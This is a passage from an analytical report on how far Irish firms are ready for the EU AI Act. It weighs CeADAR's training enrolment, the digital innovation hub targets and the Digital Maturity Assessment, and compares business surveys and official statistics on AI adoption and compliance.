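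This is closer to classifying a firm's own system than anything in CeADAR's published course outline. ADAPT warns that the tool is still in development. Its description of the law is also outdated, since it calls the Act "proposed" and places the list of regulated products in Annex II, not Annex I as in the final Act. The original proposal also lacked the exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk. If ADAPT has not updated the tool itself, it could label some systems high-risk when the law does not. A firm can use the five questions to describe its system clearly, then check the result against the current Act with the Commission's Compliance Checker.

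## What figures and surveys show about reach and readiness

Enrolment in *AI for You*, CeADAR's free course on the AI Act, more than tripled in about a year. CeADAR enrolled its 1,500th learner in 2025, according to Leonard's *CeADAR enrols 1,500th learner in AI for You online course*, which is undated and gives the date only as "this month". When CeADAR launched its prompting course in July 2026, Enterprise Ireland put the *AI for You* total at over 5,000 "subscribers". Neither organisation appears to have published how many finished.

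These figures count people, not firms. One company may have enrolled 20 staff, and some learners work for public bodies. Ireland has hundreds of thousands of enterprises, so even if every subscriber came from a different one, the course would have reached a few per cent of them at most. That isn't necessarily a poor result, because more than 96% of Irish enterprises have fewer than 10 employees, according to South East Technological University, and many of these may not use AI at all.

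Enrolment does not show that a firm complies with the Act, because a learner may not finish the course, and one who does still has to apply the rules to the firm's own systems. The number of completions and the number of different employers would better measure the course's reach, and quiz results would give some idea of what people learned.

### Clients and projects

CeADAR's entry in the EU's European Digital Innovation Hubs Network catalogue gives much broader totals, listing an "ecosystem" of over 1,200 clients and more than 300 collaborative projects since 2013. These cover all of CeADAR's AI work, including prototypes and help with finding investment, so they don't show how many organisations had help with the law. They are also old. CeADAR probably wrote the entry before its hub opened in September 2023, because it describes what selection as a hub "would enable".

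The targets for 2026 to 2029 also count activity and do not measure whether clients learn more about the AI Act. Ireland's four hubs are meant to complete 1,100 test projects, run over 200 courses and engage with organisations more than 3,000 times, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke announces €23 million to extend digitalisation services for SMEs* (2025). The Department did not give each hub's share, but an equal split would give CeADAR 275 test projects, close to the number of collaborative projects it reported for its first decade or so. The new projects may be smaller.

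### Evidence of results

Six organisations that had used CeADAR's test services, including Progressive Credit Union and the companies Profix and WorkJuggle, described their experience at a CeADAR event at the Gibson Hotel in Dublin. Enterprise Ireland reported that the panellists emphasised the support and expertise available, which had let them experiment and apply AI with confidence. It gave no figures for savings, sales or errors avoided. The event was meant to showcase the programme, so a firm with a disappointing project was unlikely to be on the panel.

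Enterprise Ireland's account mentions the Act only in connection with the online course. The credit union would have made a useful case study because credit scoring is a high-risk use, but the account doesn't cover what the credit union tested or whether it considered the Act.

The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network has a more systematic measure, the Digital Maturity Assessment, which clients complete when they start. Its members had carried out almost 16,000 assessments by mid-May 2025, according to the network's *Update on the EDIH Network's activities and impact on Europe's digital transformation* (2025). Some firms repeat the assessment later, and 90% of them scored higher the second time, according to Stake's Brussels presentation *Digital Maturity Assessment Tool* (2024). The average score was 40, and firms that started with low scores gained relatively more.

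The hubs can't take credit for all of that improvement, because many firms were adopting new technology anyway. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a hub's help from the changes firms would have made without it. Stake also found that scores rose with the time between assessments, which could reflect either the hubs' help or those other changes. The larger gains among firms that started with low scores may be partly chance, since a firm with an unusually low first score will tend to score closer to the average the next time.

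The digital maturity assessment doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act. The European Office of Cyprus' *Commission unveils new tool to help SMEs self-assess their digital maturity* lists its six areas as digital business strategy, digital readiness, digital skills, data management, automation and intelligence, and green digitalisation. A firm could raise its automation score by introducing a tool that ranks job applicants, without realising that it had taken on the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system.

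In *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme*, an independent study for the European Commission, Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues (2026) assessed the first results, from 2021 to 2024, of the EU programme that helps fund CeADAR's hub. They found that over 55,100 businesses and 25,800 public organisations had engaged with the programme and that most of its outputs were on track or complete, but that too few organisations knew about it. They say the first phase built infrastructure and networks to prepare for productivity gains in the next. Their main findings concern the whole programme, not CeADAR or firms' readiness for the Act.

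Irish officials and business representatives have also noticed the lack of good measures. The minutes of a government forum, *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026), record that one subgroup said many firms still struggled to find their way around the available support. The subgroup also stressed the need for "meaningful measures" of progress in adopting AI, although these would not measure compliance.

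### Surveys of readiness

Surveys of businesses give a better idea of how much help firms need. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) surveyed its clients, and the directors' institute, IoD Ireland, polled its members. PwC Ireland surveyed business leaders about the Act for *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* (2026). IFSC News' *Only One Third of Financial Firms Fully Prepared for EU AI Act* (2026) reports a survey of people who work in compliance by the Compliance Institute, a professional body.

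| Survey | Respondents | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Cox | 80 professionals, mostly in finance and ICT | First half of 2025 | The organisation's role under the AI Act | 61% deployer, 14% provider, 25% unsure |
| IoD Ireland | 378 directors and business leaders | 24 February to 6 March 2026 | The government's new AI rules and the Irish Bill | 65% did not understand what the rules would mean for them; 64% were not equipped for the Bill |
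| PwC Ireland | Business leaders; number not given | Published 5 May 2026 | Preparedness for the AI Act | 14% fully prepared, 70% partially |
| Compliance Institute, in IFSC News | About 150 compliance professionals, mainly in finance | Published 15 May 2026 | Financial firms' preparedness for the AI Act | One third fully prepared |

The Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025) reported that 25% of Irish companies were unclear about their obligations. The figure comes from Arthur Cox's *AI Survey 2025* (2025), where the question was "How is your organisation defined by the EU AI Act?" The headline's reference to obligations is reasonable, since a firm that can't answer that question is unlikely to know its duties in detail. The larger problem is that the 25% represents 20 of 80 respondents, all from Arthur Cox's client organisations, which are hardly typical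 of Irish companies.

Arthur Cox believes the true share is higher than 25%. Only 14% of respondents called their organisation a provider, yet 28% were developing AI tools in-house and 40% were working with other companies on bespoke ones. Some of these organisations are probably providers without realising it, but the survey doesn't prove that, because some tools may have been prototypes and some organisations developing tools may have answered "unsure". Respondents were also asked for one role per organisation, while the Act assigns roles system by system, so a bank can be the provider of its own fraud detector and the deployer of a chatbot it bought.

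The firm also suggests that respondents underestimate the Act, since only 14% expected it to affect them greatly. This is less convincing, because the provider of a minimal-risk tool has few duties even if it wrote all the code. Some of the respondents who expected a smaller effect may therefore have been right.

The claim that nearly two-thirds of directors are unprepared comes from the IoD Ireland poll. That poll is larger and more recent, but its 64% figure concerns the Irish Bill, not the duties in the EU Act. The Bill dealt mainly with regulators and penalties, and the government had published only an overview of it when the directors answered, so they could hardly have prepared for it in detail. Their answers on governance are easier to interpret. 48% of boards had formally discussed AI governance in the past year, and 33% of organisations had a strategy that covered the use of AI.

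PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* reports on readiness for the EU AI Act itself. Besides the two groups in the table, 9% of respondents were minimally prepared and 7% were not prepared at all. "Partially prepared" could describe a firm that has trained its staff or one that has held a single meeting, so the challenges respondents reported are more informative. Limited internal expertise was a challenge for 53%, budget or resources for 37%, and unclear requirements for 30%. A free course can help with limited expertise, though knowing the rules is only part of the expertise a firm needs.

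Three of the four sponsors had help to offer firms worried about AI governance. Arthur Cox and PwC sell advice on it, and IoD Ireland was about to launch a toolkit for its members. This may have influenced which figures the three put first, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The finding most relevant to CeADAR is that only 25% of Arthur Cox's respondents had approved AI literacy training for employees and board members, although the literacy duty had applied since February 2025. The respondents were mostly finance and technology organisations that could afford a leading law firm. Smaller firms were probably even less likely to have approved training, and a free three-hour course is a sensible place for them to start.

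### Why estimates of AI use differ

Arthur Cox also found that 97% of organisations were using AI, while the official figure for the same year was 20%, according to *Information Society Statistics* (2026) from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). The official figure was 15% in 2024 and, according to the CSO's *Digital Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 8% in 2023. Ireland is level with the EU average but well behind Denmark, where the figure is 42%.

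Part of the gap comes from who answered. The CSO found AI in use at 58% of enterprises with 250 or more people, 29% of medium-sized ones and 17% of those with 10 to 49. A sample of a big law firm's clients probably leans towards larger firms, and towards finance and technology. But size alone can't explain the gap, because even large enterprises were far below 97%.

The rest of the difference probably has a lot to do with what each survey counts as use. The lowest stage in Arthur Cox's *AI Adoption Trends* is that employees have access to certain generative AI models, and the next is that the organisation has started to identify potential uses. Only 10% of respondents called AI fundamental to their operations. The CSO asks whether the enterprise uses particular technologies, such as data mining or natural language generation. A manager with two employees who draft emails using a free chatbot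 could easily report AI use to Arthur Cox but not to the CSO.

IoD Ireland's figure falls in between. In its poll, 61% of organisations had implemented AI to a certain or high degree, and another 34% were evaluating it. Growth in the few months between the period the CSO covered and the poll would not account for the threefold difference in their figures.

For Irish firms in general, the CSO's figure is the best guide to deliberate use of AI by the business. It may understate how many firms have a literacy duty, because that duty can also arise when staff use a chatbot for work under the firm's authority. The CSO's size classes start at 10 people, so its figures are a poor guide to the very small firms that make up most Irish enterprises.

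### The Department's assessment of small firms

The surveys seem to conflict with the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's view of the EU AI Act. The Department's *AI Act* (2025) includes an SME Test, which assesses how a law will affect smaller firms. In it, the Department expects few or no obligations for most businesses that use AI to raise productivity or serve customers better. Typical low-risk uses include transcription, marketing, stock control and scheduling.

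That expectation is broadly right, but the Department overstates it. It says obligations apply only to high-risk applications, but then lists transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content. The literacy duty, which took effect in the month of the assessment, also covers low-risk uses. The Department relied partly on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which examined the original proposal before ChatGPT made generative AI common in offices.

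In the assessment, the Department ticked "yes" to having an estimate of how many SMEs the Act affects, but gave no figure in the section on affected businesses. It ticked "no" to compliance costs, yet acknowledged that SMEs developing high-risk applications would bear costs similar to those of large companies. It noted that the EU's framework envisaged digital innovation hubs supporting SMEs "in their compliance with the new rules". The only such support from CeADAR that it described in any detail was the online course.

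The surveys and the Department can both be right, because a firm can have few duties and not know what they are. Of 100 small firms that use AI, for example, five might use it to rank job applicants. The Department could correctly say that most of the 100 have few obligations, and a survey could correctly find that 25 are unsure of their role. Most of those 25 would need only a short check and some basic training to resolve their uncertainty.

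The five with ranking tools have much more to do, and some of them may be among the 75 that feel sure of their role. A firm can correctly call itself a deployer and still not know that its tool is high-risk. Arthur Cox's question would not identify such firms because it covered roles, not the risk level of each system. Researchers would have to ask firms what they use AI for and compare the answers with Annex III. CeADAR could ask clients the same question during their first assessment, when it already asks about their technology.
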